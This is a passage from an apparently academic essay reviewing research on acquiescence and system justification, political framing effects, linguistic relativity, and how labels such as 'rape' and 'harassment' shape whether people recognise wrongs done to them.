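Some findings do support the theory. In a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they did not support the political system as a whole more strongly, and Māori supported it least. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* tested 715,721 online participants from 14 nations on how quickly they paired each group with good and bad words, and found that members of disadvantaged groups tended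 to favour the advantaged group. Such a test may detect which stereotypes people know rather than which they believe. Valdes (2025), in *Across borders and time*, followed New Zealanders through their 2023 election and found that their support for the system mostly matched their interests. But some disadvantaged people kept defending the system after their side lost, and their sense that the system was under threat explained this better than optimism did.

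Jost and his colleagues have replied that they expect disadvantaged people to defend the system more strongly than advantaged people only under certain conditions. More recently, some supporters of the theory have proposed that feeling that one has little power matters more than having low status. They can also point out that people might want to see their society as fair even if the rich have more reason to. But the hypothesis the critics tested came from Jost's group, which wrote in 2004 that the people most disadvantaged by existing arrangements are the most likely to defend them.

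The two sides also disagree about motives. Jost expects disadvantaged people to defend the system more if they feel little attachment to their own group. Chuma Owuamalam and other critics expect more support from those who feel strongly attached, at least where the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate, because they may hope that their group will rise within it. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined 359 results from 84 papers, covering 395,855 people. Among low-status groups, it found practically no relation between attachment and support, except for a positive relation where status differences were stable or legitimate. This fits the critics' prediction better, but several of those critics carried out the analysis.

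The same answer to these surveys can also mean different things. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that people of every status endorsed American ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the existing one, and that low-status people were more likely to notice that outcomes fell short of those ideals. For example, a cleaner who agrees that hard work should pay may mean that her own wages are too low.

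Together, the surveys make it unlikely that disadvantaged people generally believe in the system more than the people it favours. They fit Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's view that belief is firmest near the top. But Lukes's argument depends on a different comparison, between what disadvantaged people accept now and what they would accept with other information or concepts. Even modest belief in the system might prevent a protest. If Jost is right about the motive, people may come to justify the system without anyone leading them to, as Elster also argues.

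### What to look for

Several explanations for a person's acquiescence can be true at once, and most observations fit more than one of them. A researcher should therefore decide in advance what would count as evidence for each, including the explanation that the person is content.

| Explanation for the silence | Observation that favours it | What else could produce the same observation |
|---|---|---|
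| Contentment | People who know the facts and the alternatives decline a safe chance to change things | They gave up wanting the change long ago, or doubt that the chance is safe |
| Fear | They complain in private or anonymously, and in public once the threat of reprisal ends | New allies arrived at the same time |
| Resignation | They call the arrangement unjust but expect protest to fail, and join in after others succeed | They were afraid to go first |
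| Need for a living | They object once they have savings or other work | They no longer fear dismissal |
| False belief | They object after learning a specific fact that someone had hidden or misstated | Whoever told them also offered help |
| Missing or altered concept | They already know the facts and face the same risks, but object after learning a new way to classify what happens to them | They are saying what the researcher seems to want |
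| Wish to see the system as fair | They defend it more when it seems under threat, even at a cost to themselves | They are loyal to their nation or party |

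## How much does wording change political judgements?

People's answers about how fair their society is depend partly on how the interviewer words the question. Psychologists and political scientists have run hundreds of experiments on such effects. They randomly divide people into groups, present the same issue to each group in a different way, and compare the responses. If the groups are large, any sizeable difference between them almost certainly comes from the presentation. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of wording by itself, which they cannot do from the history of the black lung campaign.

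### The same facts, described differently

Equivalency framing means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In 1988, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two economic programmes. The first would bring 10 per cent unemployment and 12 per cent inflation, and the second 5 per cent unemployment and 17 per cent inflation. The second programme was chosen by 64 per cent of people, but by only 46 per cent when the researchers described the same programmes as giving 90 and 95 per cent employment. Halving unemployment sounds like a bigger achievement than raising employment from 90 to 95 per cent, although the same number of people get jobs.

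In emphasis framing, different presentations of an issue stress different considerations. Thomas Nelson and colleagues (1997) showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold its rally.

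A change of opinion is easier to defend when it follows a change in emphasis than when it follows an equivalent description of the same facts. A student who had not thought about the risk of violence learned something relevant from the public order report, so she may have changed her mind for a good reason. This makes emphasis framing hard to separate from ordinary argument, yet most of the evidence comes from emphasis framing. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only about a tenth used equivalent descriptions.

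Sahn and her colleagues' own experiments are a useful addition because they concern real problems.

 

Sahn and colleagues told some people in a representative sample of American adults what share of Americans have safe drinking water, and told others what share do not. They did the same for high school graduation, marine pollution and access to hospitals. People who read the negative version were more worried and angrier, judged the problem more serious, and were more likely to think it deserved the government's attention. But describing a remedy as reducing bad outcomes rather than increasing good ones made no difference to support for it. The researchers tested problems and remedies separately, so the results do not show whether the extra anger would have led anyone to support a policy.

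The choice between equivalent descriptions can carry information. Sports commentators tend to mention a team's losses when it is doing badly, so a listener who hears that a team has lost 40 per cent of its games may reasonably infer that this is worse than usual. Someone who reads that 10 per cent of households have unsafe water may likewise infer that the figure used to be lower. That inference is sensible because the wording is a clue to the writer's opinion, though the clue may be misleading.

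### What a frame needs from its audience

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe three conditions for a frame to work. The consideration it stresses must be available, meaning the hearer already has it in memory and understands it. It must be accessible, meaning it comes to mind when she forms her opinion. She must also find it applicable, meaning relevant to the issue and reasonably convincing. For the free speech report to influence a student, she has to know what a right to free speech is, think of it when someone asks her about the Klan, and accept that it covers people who want to frighten their neighbours.

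Nelson and colleagues found that frames affected judgements mainly by changing how much importance people gave to ideas already in their minds. In a follow-up experiment, they timed how quickly participants recognised words connected with each frame, and the frames made little difference to recognition speed. But participants gave more or less weight to public order depending on which frame they had seen.

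A frame therefore works only on concepts the hearer already has. If a miner thinks breathlessness is a normal part of aging, a speech that presents lung disease as a matter of workers' rights will probably leave him unmoved unless the speaker first explains that dust causes the breathlessness. That explanation would teach him a concept rather than frame an issue. Most framing experiments use familiar ideas such as freedom, cost and safety, so they are poor evidence about what happens to people who lack a concept.

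Johansson (2025), in *Frames in thought and Schema development*, comes closer to that question. He ran two experiments that followed participants over time, one about schools and one about antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. He analysed what participants wrote in their own words rather than giving them fixed answers to choose from. They added considerations from the news stories to their existing views of the issue. This is a smaller change than learning to classify something in a new way.

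Frames also seem to have narrow effects. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) tested whether a frame about terrorism changed opinions on other subjects, such as crime, and found only a small effect on closely related issues. The source matters too. In an experiment by Druckman, an article about a Klan rally influenced readers if it appeared to come from the *New York Times* but not if it appeared to come from the *National Enquirer*, a celebrity gossip tabloid.

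### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 political framing experiments, with 64,083 participants in total. It measured effects using d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For example, if people rate a policy from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.41 is a difference of about 8 points.

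The average effect was 0.41 for attitudes, 0.47 for emotions and 0.11 for behaviour. In studies where participants met rival frames, it was 0.18. One can translate these figures into levels of support by assuming that attitudes in each group follow a bell curve and that people support a policy if their attitude is above a certain point. If half of one group supports a policy, a shift of 0.41 would put support in the other group at about 66 per cent, a shift of 0.18 at about 57 per cent, and a shift of 0.11 at about 54 per cent.

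The figures also depend on the comparison used, because some framing experiments compare a frame with its opposite and others compare it with no frame. If the audiences of a free speech report and a public order report differ by 0.41, each report may have moved its own audience by only about 0.2. A large average can therefore overstate how much a single speaker changes opinion by using a frame instead of saying nothing.

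Amsalem and Zoizner call the effect on behaviour negligible and conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose. That seems right for an individual, but a small average effect can matter in a large population. If 10 per cent of people would sign a petition anyway, a shift of 0.11 raises the figure to about 12 per cent, or 20,000 more signatures in a city of a million adults. Behaviour also plausibly changes less than attitudes, since signing a petition takes time and may carry risks that giving an opinion does not.

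Published averages may also be too high, because researchers find it easier to publish a striking result than a null one. The effect in the best-known equivalency experiment, for example, shrank by about half in a later replication. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people in 1981 that a disease threatened 600 lives. When the options mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options mentioned deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the certain outcome. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, with a d of about 0.6.

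### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Changing a single phrase produces one of the largest known differences. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". The survey researcher Tom Smith reported in 1987 that support for more spending averaged 39 percentage points higher under the second wording. A rise from 25 to 64 per cent, for example, would give a d of about 1, more than twice the average in Amsalem and Zoizner's analysis.

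The two phrases are not quite equivalent, though. Many Americans take "welfare" to mean cash payments to adults who could work, while "assistance to the poor" could include school meals or medical care. Smith thought that "welfare" also brought waste and bureaucracy to mind. The political scientist Martin Gilens later argued that many white Americans associated it with Black people whom they considered lazy. Respondents may therefore be judging two categories of spending, with different expectations about who receives the money and whether they deserve it. That makes the result more relevant to the power of concepts than those of most framing experiments, because the words appear to change how people classify a policy as well as which features they notice.

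A survey answer may also reveal little about what someone wants the government to do. A respondent who thinks the country spends too much on welfare might support more government spending on food for poor families if somebody described it to her. A politician who always says "welfare" could keep her from connecting the two, but only if she would not do so on her own.

Wording can also lead people to false conclusions. In an experiment reported in *Reform, Rescue, or Run Out of Money?* (Jerit, 2006), many phrases from the American debate of 1998–99 over Social Security, the public pension system, led people to draw incorrect inferences about the system's finances. Someone who hears that the system will "run out of money" might expect her pension to disappear, but official projections at the time implied that taxes would still cover most of the promised benefits after the reserves had gone.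 She could use the projections to correct this mistake without needing a new concept.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Politicians often use metaphors, such as "fighting" inflation or "injecting" money into an economy. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) tested whether such metaphors change what people want done. Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but both gave the same statistics. In one of the experiments, 71 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about a virus. Those who read about a virus more often wanted to look for causes and reform society. When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the statistics and few mentioned the metaphor.

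This would be a striking case of influence that people do not notice, but later results are mixed. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four similar experiments, adding a version of the report without a metaphor, and found no reliable effect of either metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinions about the policy options had changed since their first studies, and they reported the effect again after reclassifying the options. The effect may be real, but a result that depends on such details does not support the claim that one word can direct a population's thinking about crime.

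Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They left out the original beast and virus experiments, which had no version without a metaphor for comparison. Overall, metaphorical frames shifted people's responses by a d of 0.11 compared with literal ones. The effect was only 0.04 for frames made up of metaphorical words, such as "under fire" and "casualties" to describe the euro crisis. On the assumptions used earlier, an effect of 0.04 would raise support from 50 to about 52 per cent.

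Brugman and colleagues found an effect of 0.22 for what they call metaphorical concepts. This seems to support the view that concepts matter more than words, but their definition is broad. It includes news stories that concentrate on election candidates' tactics, even without any obvious metaphor, because tactics belong to war. Such stories leave out much of what the candidates propose. A reader who becomes more cynical may be responding to the emphasis on tactics, without thinking of the election as a war.

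Metaphors affected beliefs (effect size 0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. None of the studies measured political behaviour. The effect was smaller in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter (0.05) than in journal articles (0.13). This difference could arise because journals prefer positive results, or it could be due to chance.

### When people hear both sides

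In most political disputes, people hear more than one frame. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested the effect of presenting arguments for both free speech and public order before asking people about an extremist group's rally. People who heard both mostly took the side that fitted their general values. A frame that can change someone's answer when heard alone may therefore have little effect once an opponent raises the other consideration.

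Rival frames do not always cancel out. Chong and Druckman found that a strong argument can beat a weak one even when people hear the weak one more often. When they presented opposing arguments weeks apart in a later study, many people favoured whichever they had heard last, apparently because the effect of the first had faded. An actor with more money or better timing could therefore gain an advantage even in an open debate.

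Competition between frames protects people only if they hear the competing frames. A person who relied on one source for everything, such as a state broadcaster or an AI system, might hear few rival frames even in a country where politicians argue constantly. The average effect of 0.18 in studies with competing frames would then be a poor estimate of the effect on her.

### A Swiss referendum and the "death panels"

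Many framing experiments concern issues on which participants have no settled opinion. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) instead studied a heated Swiss referendum on automatically deporting foreigners who committed certain crimes. In the week before the vote in November 2010, interviewers telephoned 914 voters. Some heard the argument that deportation would reduce crime, and others heard that it would violate basic rights. Other groups heard which party supported or opposed the proposal, either alone or together with the argument. A control group heard nothing.

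On average, none of these messages clearly changed how people intended to vote. Bechtel and colleagues describe their estimates as fairly precise, but the groups were small. The crime argument raised intended support by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 17. An effect of 0.18 would be a rise of about 7 points, so the study cannot rule out an effect of that size, though it is better evidence against much larger ones.

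The researchers also argue that messages from either side strengthened people's existing loyalties. For example, supporters of the left-wing Social Democrats became less favourable to deportation after hearing that it violated basic rights. But of the 24 estimated effects on supporters of the two main rival parties, only two were statistically significant, about as many as chance could produce at the researchers' loosest threshold. The estimates for Social Democrats all point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all use the same control group.

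Bechtel and colleagues give two possible explanations for the small average effect. Voters may have had firm opinions that no frame could change, or the campaign may already have changed their minds, so that hearing the same argument again made no difference. An experiment in the last week of a campaign cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first suggests that framing is weak on important issues, but if the second is correct, framing may have been strong a few months earlier.

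The American debate over President Obama's health care law provides evidence over a longer period. In 2009, the former vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin claimed that officials on "death panels" would decide who deserved care. Nyhan's *Why the "Death Panel" Myth Wouldn't Die* treats this claim as factual misinformation. Many commentators thought the phrase had turned the public against the reform. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins tested whether such rhetoric had shaped opinion by comparing the arguments senators used with the reasons ordinary Americans gave for their views. The Incidental Economist's *Talking about Obamacare* explains that if senators had been leading opinion, the public should have started using an argument more some time after senators did. Instead, senators' arguments varied a great deal while the public's stayed much the same.

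People had settled on their reasons before Palin's post. The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog, reports that opponents in four surveys used words such as "cost", "pay" and "control", while supporters talked about "help", "afford" and "children". Both groups were already using these words in July 2009. But politicians may have influenced those reasons earlier. Republicans had attacked President Clinton's health plan in 1993 as an expansion of government, and Americans who worried about government control in 2009 may have learned to think of health care that way then.

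Some evidence also suggests that rhetoric influences opinion in the short term. *Responsive Partisanship* compares opinion during the Clinton and Obama debates and finds that modest changes in support seemed to follow changes in politicians' rhetoric. Party loyalty was by far the best predictor of people's views. Politicians may also have adjusted their rhetoric to public opinion, so the pattern does not prove that their words caused the changes.

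Opinion shifted more when the law was in danger. *Stable Condition* (Hopkins 2023) reports that 40 per cent of Americans viewed the law favourably in January 2015, a year after its main provisions took effect. Approval rose after Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans tried to repeal the law, reaching 53 per cent in November 2018. The threat of repeal gave people who stood to lose their insurance a reason to reconsider, which slogans had not done. The increase is a d of about 0.33, close to the average effect of framing on attitudes in experiments, but it was nationwide and lasted long enough to matter in an election.

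John Zaller, whose work did much to persuade political scientists that public opinion follows elites, has since conceded that he understated the force of opinions elites cannot easily shape. He adds that citizens may be unable to express some of these opinions in surveys. An experiment that measures only survey answers could therefore overstate how much elites have changed what people care about.

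### Hearing one frame for a lifetime

A typical experiment presents one message, makes sure people read it, and asks for their opinion a few minutes later. Each of these features can make the effect larger than in ordinary life, where people ignore most political messages and forget many others. Participants may also have no earlier opinion to defend. The average of 0.41 therefore does not measure the lasting effect of a slogan.

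The same experiments may understate what years of exposure can do. Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure in studies that included several. If effects accumulate, the total depends heavily on how much of each one lasts until the next exposure. Suppose that a weekly news programme shifts its viewers' attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations each time, and that half of the total shift fades before the next programme. The total will level off at 0.2. If only a tenth fades each week, it will level off at 1, enough to raise support from 50 to 84 per cent. The tenth repetition probably adds less than the first, so the real total would be smaller. Still, two frames with the same effect in a laboratory could have very different effects on a population if those effects fade at different rates.

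A control group is also hard to find. If everyone in a country has heard since childhood that poverty results from laziness, people in the control group have heard it too. Repeating this frame to the other group may change nothing, and a researcher could conclude that the frame has no effect when its full effect was already present in both groups. She would learn more by testing whether an unfamiliar alternative changed people's minds.

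Comparing places where people have heard different frames for years avoids some of these difficulties, but such places usually differ in other ways too. The "welfare" question is a partial substitute, because Americans have heard the word used with contempt for decades. Most still want the government to spend more on the poor when an interviewer asks about "assistance" instead. Hearing a hostile label for so long has evidently not removed their wish to help, though it may have kept many of them from seeing welfare as a way to do so.

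## Does having a word for something change what people notice?

Americans asked about "welfare" also know the phrase "assistance to the poor", whereas someone who has never had a word for a thing might not notice it at all.

Linguists and psychologists have tested whether words change what people notice mainly with colours and numbers, where they can measure noticing without asking for opinions. They call the idea Whorfian, after Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist of the 1930s who argued that people's language shapes how they see the world. In the strong version, people cannot think about something if they have no word for it. In the weak version they can, but a word makes a distinction quicker to draw, easier to remember or easier to share. An actor who controlled a vocabulary could make a grievance unthinkable if the strong version were true, but could only make it harder to spot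 and explain if just the weak version is true.

### Two Russian words for blue

Russian speakers have no general word for blue, so they have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this habit makes them faster at telling blues apart. Participants saw three blue squares and pressed a key to show which of the bottom two exactly matched the one on top. Sometimes the bottom squares were both *goluboy* or both *siniy*, and sometimes there was one of each.

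When the shades were close, Russian speakers averaged 1,288 milliseconds if the squares had the same name and 1,164 if they had different names. English speakers showed no such difference. The Russian speakers lost this advantage when they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number during the task, but kept it when they remembered a visual pattern instead. They seem to have been using the words as they looked, since rehearsing a number would not have removed an advantage that came from better eyesight for blue.

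The English speakers also had the concept. When asked to sort the same colours into light blue and dark blue, they drew the line in almost exactly the same place as the Russian speakers. The experiment therefore compares people who must make the distinction whenever they name a blue with people who make it when they need to.

Even this modest effect is in doubt. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, point out that dark shades are harder to tell apart, so slow responses to pairs of dark blues may have raised the average response time for squares with the same name. They repeated the task with 15 of the original 20 colours and more trials for each pair. Russian speakers were faster at the boundary between light blue and green but not at the one between the two blues. Their explanation does not obviously account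 for the effect of rehearsing numbers, because dark shades should be just as hard to tell apart while someone is memorising digits, but Winawer and colleagues ran only four trials for each pair of colours.

Evidence from brain recordings has weakened too. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) studied Greek speakers, who also have two words for blue. An early brain response to an unexpected change of shade was larger for blues than for greens, which suggested that the words affected perception before attention was involved. In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) showed the same colours to 27 Russian speakers and found no reliable difference between the responses to blue and green. In this and two further experiments, the response depended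 on how strongly the colours contrasted with their background. The researchers think colour categories probably matter only when a task calls for them.

*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes memory experiments in which people see a colour briefly and then have to pick it out from a pair. They do better if their language has different names for the two colours. English speakers have this advantage at the boundary between green and blue, while speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, have it at the boundaries between their own colour terms. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses such results as banal, because someone who remembers both an image and a name has two chances to get the answer right. But people also rely on memory when deciding whether to complain, so even a banal effect could matter.

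Perception can also shape vocabulary. A researcher quoted by BioEd Online mentions a suggestion that strong sunlight yellows the lens or damages the retina, which might explain why many tropical peoples use one word for blue and green. In that case, they would lack separate words because they do not see the difference well.

### Counting without numbers

The Pirahã, about 700 people in the Brazilian Amazon, offer a better test of the strong version because their language appears to have no number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues laid out ten spools of thread, removed them one at a time, and asked how many were left. Some speakers used the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six spools.

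The researchers then asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. With the spools in a line in front of them, participants were right on 54 of 56 trials. They were right on only 24 of 56 when the experimenter hid the spools first, and on 12 of 36 when she dropped them one by one into a cup. Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã understand that one more or one fewer makes a difference, although they have no word for "one". They lack a way of carrying an exact quantity in memory. The same team found that English speakers perform like the Pirahã when they are unable to count (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008, *Language as a Cognitive Technology*).

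The near-perfect score is the crucial evidence against the strong version, and another team failed to repeat it. Caleb Everett's *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013) describes the same tests on 14 Pirahã from a different village. They did exactly as well as the people Frank and colleagues tested when the spools were hidden, but matched visible spools correctly on only 32 of 56 trials. Everett suggests this may be because a linguist, Keren Madora, had lived in the village Frank and colleagues tested, invented number words in Pirahã and taught people there to count with them. Frank and colleagues did not know this, and Everett cannot be sure it caused the difference. If it did, learning a few number words may have improved people's performance even when the spools were visible and they had nothing to remember.

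A comparison within a single population avoids some of these problems. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested 30 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. Participants matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. Pitt and colleagues conclude that number words make it possible, not just easier, to think about large exact numbers. But Tsimane' who can count further may also have had more schooling or more use for exact quantities. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a different result in Australia, where Indigenous children whose languages lack words for high exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Indigenous children used the positions of objects instead of counting.

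The strong version may therefore be partly right about large numbers, which are hard to picture, but there is little evidence for it when people can see the things in question. A woman can see a man's hand on her shoulder as easily as a spool on a table, but she has to piece together a pattern of such incidents, spread over several jobs and many years, from memory, as Connie Korbel did at the Ithaca meeting. A shared term might help people with grievances keep track of such incidents, although experiments on spools cannot show that it does.

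### Harassment that people do not call harassment

Surveys of women at work get very different answers depending on whether they use the term "sexual harassment". Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues (2003), in *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States*, combined 55 random samples totalling more than 86,000 respondents. On average, 58 per cent of women reported potentially harassing behaviour at work, but only 24 per cent reported having experienced sexual harassment.

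It does not follow that a third of women had been harassed without noticing, partly because researchers define harassment in several ways. Social scientists consider both specific behaviours and how the recipient experiences them (Cortina and Areguin, 2021). The legal definition discussed in *Sexual Harassment at Work* (O'Leary-Kelly et al., 2009) requires conduct that involves a sexual bargain over someone's job or creates a hostile environment. The psychological definition requires only that the person feels harassed. A woman who has heard one crude joke in ten years might tick an item on a list of behaviours, yet reasonably deny that anyone harassed her.

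A list also reminds people of incidents they would otherwise forget to mention. The two averages come from different kinds of survey, so they do not show how many of the women who reported a behaviour would have rejected the label. Researchers need to ask the same women about both the behaviour and the label to find out.

### Assaults that people do not call rape

Research on rape comes closer to doing this. Researchers ask women about specific acts, such as intercourse a man obtained by force, and then ask those who say yes whether they have been raped. Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-analysis of the prevalence of unacknowledged rape*, found that more than half of women whose experience met a definition of rape did not call it that. They note that many instead described it as a "miscommunication" or "bad sex". The psychologist Mary Koss introduced the term "unacknowledged rape" for this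 in the 1980s.

The wording of survey questions affects whether women report rape. In *The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (2000), Bonnie Fisher, Francis Cullen and Michael Turner compared two 1997 telephone surveys, each of more than 4,000 American college women. One described sexual acts explicitly, while the other asked about crimes and unwanted sexual activity in more general terms. In the explicit survey, 1.7 per cent of women reported a completed rape since the start of the academic year, compared with 0.16 per cent in the other. Many women evidently remembered events that they did not report when asked in general terms, though some may have kept quiet because the general questions made it less clear that such answers were welcome.

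Counting these women as unaware of a wrong invites a serious objection. In the national survey of students that Koss and her colleagues published in 1987, only 27 per cent of the women they classified as rape victims considered themselves victims of rape. Neil Gilbert, a professor of social welfare, argued that the researchers were overruling the women. He objected particularly to a question about unwanted intercourse after a man had given the woman alcohol or drugs, which could describe a regretted evening as well as an assault. Polsby had the same worry about "real" interests. Gilbert's objection is strong for vaguely worded questions but much weaker for questions about physical force. A woman who reports that a man held her down while she resisted has described a rape under almost any definition, whatever she calls it.

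Nearly all of these women know the word "rape", but they differ over what it covers. Arnold Kahn and colleagues (1994) found that women who did not acknowledge a rape were more likely to picture a typical rape as a violent attack by a stranger. This alone proves little, since a woman may adopt that picture afterwards to avoid applying the word to what a boyfriend did. Zoë Peterson and Charlene Muehlenhard's *Was It Rape?* (2004) found a more specific connection. For example, women who believed that it isn't rape unless the victim fights back were less likely to call their own experience rape if they had not fought back. A general reluctance to use the word would not easily explain why this belief mattered most among women who had not fought back. The study was small, but it is some of the best evidence that the boundary of a concept affects whether people recognise a wrong done to them.

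### Does the label change what happens next?

Calling an experience rape could make a woman feel better, because she stops blaming herself, or worse, because she comes to see something unpleasant as a trauma. Littleton, Rhatigan and Axsom (2007) conclude from their review, *Unacknowledged Rape*, that unacknowledged rape may have distressing consequences. Wilson calls the findings on psychological effects mixed. Among low-income women outside universities, for instance, those who acknowledged a rape and those who did not were similarly depressed and equally likely to have told somebody.

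In *Outcomes of Self-Labeling Sexual Harassment* (1999), Vicki Magley and colleagues compared women who had experienced similar behaviour at work but differed in whether they called it harassment. Both groups had similar problems with their health, work and state of mind, so the harm evidently did not depend on using the word.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the label. More violent assaults are more distressing and also easier to recognise as rape, so women who use the word may feel worse because their assaults were more violent. Distress may also lead a woman to a counsellor who calls the experience rape. Or she may tell a friend who supplies the word, in which case talking about the assault led to the label rather than the other way round. Controlling statistically for the violence of the assault solves only part of this problem. Researchers could not ethically assign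 labels to victims at random, but they could randomly choose which universities teach students a fuller definition of rape, then track what the students report.

Whether people complain depends on much more than whether they recognise a wrong. In the explicit survey by Fisher and her colleagues, women had reported fewer than 5 per cent of completed and attempted rapes to the police. About two-thirds of those who had not reported a completed rape said they did not think it was serious enough, which could reflect how they classified it. But around 40 per cent said they lacked proof, and a similar share feared reprisals. Such fears are realistic in some workplaces. At a large American police agency, few of the harassing incidents that staff described had led to a formal complaint, and those who complained often suffered severe retaliation. A better concept would probably help a woman who thinks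 an assault was too minor to report, but would do little for one who expects her colleagues to punish her.

### A new pronoun in Sweden

When the subject is less painful, researchers can randomly assign the words people use. Swedes have traditionally used *han* for "he" and *hon* for "she". Campaigners promoted a neutral pronoun, *hen*, and the Swedish Academy added it to its dictionary in 2015. In *Language Influences Mass Opinion toward Gender and LGBT Equality* (2019), Margit Tavits and Efrén Pérez tested whether using *hen* affects political attitudes.

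Three survey experiments included about 3,400 Swedes in total. Participants described a drawing of a figure of no obvious sex, using an assigned pronoun. They later completed a short story about a politician and chose the politician's name. Those who had used the gender-neutral *hen* were less likely to choose a man's name than those who had used *han* ("he"). People who were less quick to think of men also tended to have more favourable attitudes to women and to gay and transgender people in public life.

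The experiment gives good evidence that pronouns affect how readily people think of men, because Tavits and Pérez assigned the pronouns at random. They did not randomly assign how readily people thought of men, so the link between that and political attitudes is still a correlation. Swedes may think of female politicians more easily because they already support equality.

The word "she" had nearly the same effects as *hen*, so people did not need a new concept to think less often of men. This looks more like framing than like learning to see something for the first time. As in most framing experiments, the effects appeared within a single survey, so they do not show what years of using *hen* would do.

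### Categories that widen by themselves

In the Swedish case, identifiable people promoted a word, but concepts can also shift without anyone promoting a change. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the researchers made blue dots steadily rarer after the first 200 dots. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people to be consistent, or paying them for it, did not remove the effect.

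The same pattern appeared with more serious judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to judge fairly neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants decided whether to approve proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The experiments on Russian blues produced a similar result. When Martinovic and colleagues (2020) showed light blues more often, participants moved the boundary between light and dark blue towards lighter shades, so they called more colours dark as dark colours became scarcer. The boundary between light blue and green did not move. Some categories are apparently more stable than others, so social concepts may not all behave like the purple and blue dots.

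Levari and colleagues also found that people counted fewer shades as blue when blue dots became more common. If social judgements work the same way, a woman in an office where men constantly grope their colleagues may reserve the word "harassment" for the worst cases. Her employer would benefit from this narrow standard without doing anything to promote it. But the experiments took a single session, whereas people's ideas of harassment develop over years, partly through argument with others.

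In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argues that psychologists have widened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice since about the 1970s. They have applied some concepts to new kinds of case. For example, early researchers applied "bullying" to children at school, and later ones applied it to adults at work. They have also included milder cases, as when researchers dropped the requirement that bullying be repeated or intentional. Haslam thinks growing sensitivity to harm is one cause. Levari's mechanism could be another, since people may notice lesser harms as serious ones decline, but we can't separate its effect from those of deliberate campaigning or new research using Haslam's history.

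The change is not uniform. Yu Xiao and colleagues (2023) found that the words that appear near "anxiety" and "depression" in psychology articles and ordinary American texts had become more severe. If the concepts had spread to milder cases, those words should have become less severe.

A wider concept can reveal harms that a narrow one leaves out. An office worker whose manager humiliates her every week is more likely to be heard if her employer recognises that adults can be bullied. But if people also call a single curt email bullying, a colleague who hears that she was bullied will know less about what happened. Brodie Dakin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*. They taught people about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment using severe examples, mild examples or a mixture. People taught with mild examples generally thought the whole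 category less serious. This is the dilution Morgan describes, and it gives him some of the experimental support he lacks. It also means that someone who wanted people to take harassment less seriously could widen the term instead of suppressing it.

### How strong is the link to recognition?

People rarely seem to miss a wrong entirely because they lack a word for it, at least when the wrong is a visible act. The better-supported danger is that they know the word but define it in a way that excludes their own experience. Peterson and Muehlenhard found evidence of this for rape, and Dakin and colleagues showed experimentally that the examples people learn can affect how seriously they take a category. Whoever chooses those examples could therefore plausibly influence what people recognise as wrong, even if the vocabulary stayed the same.

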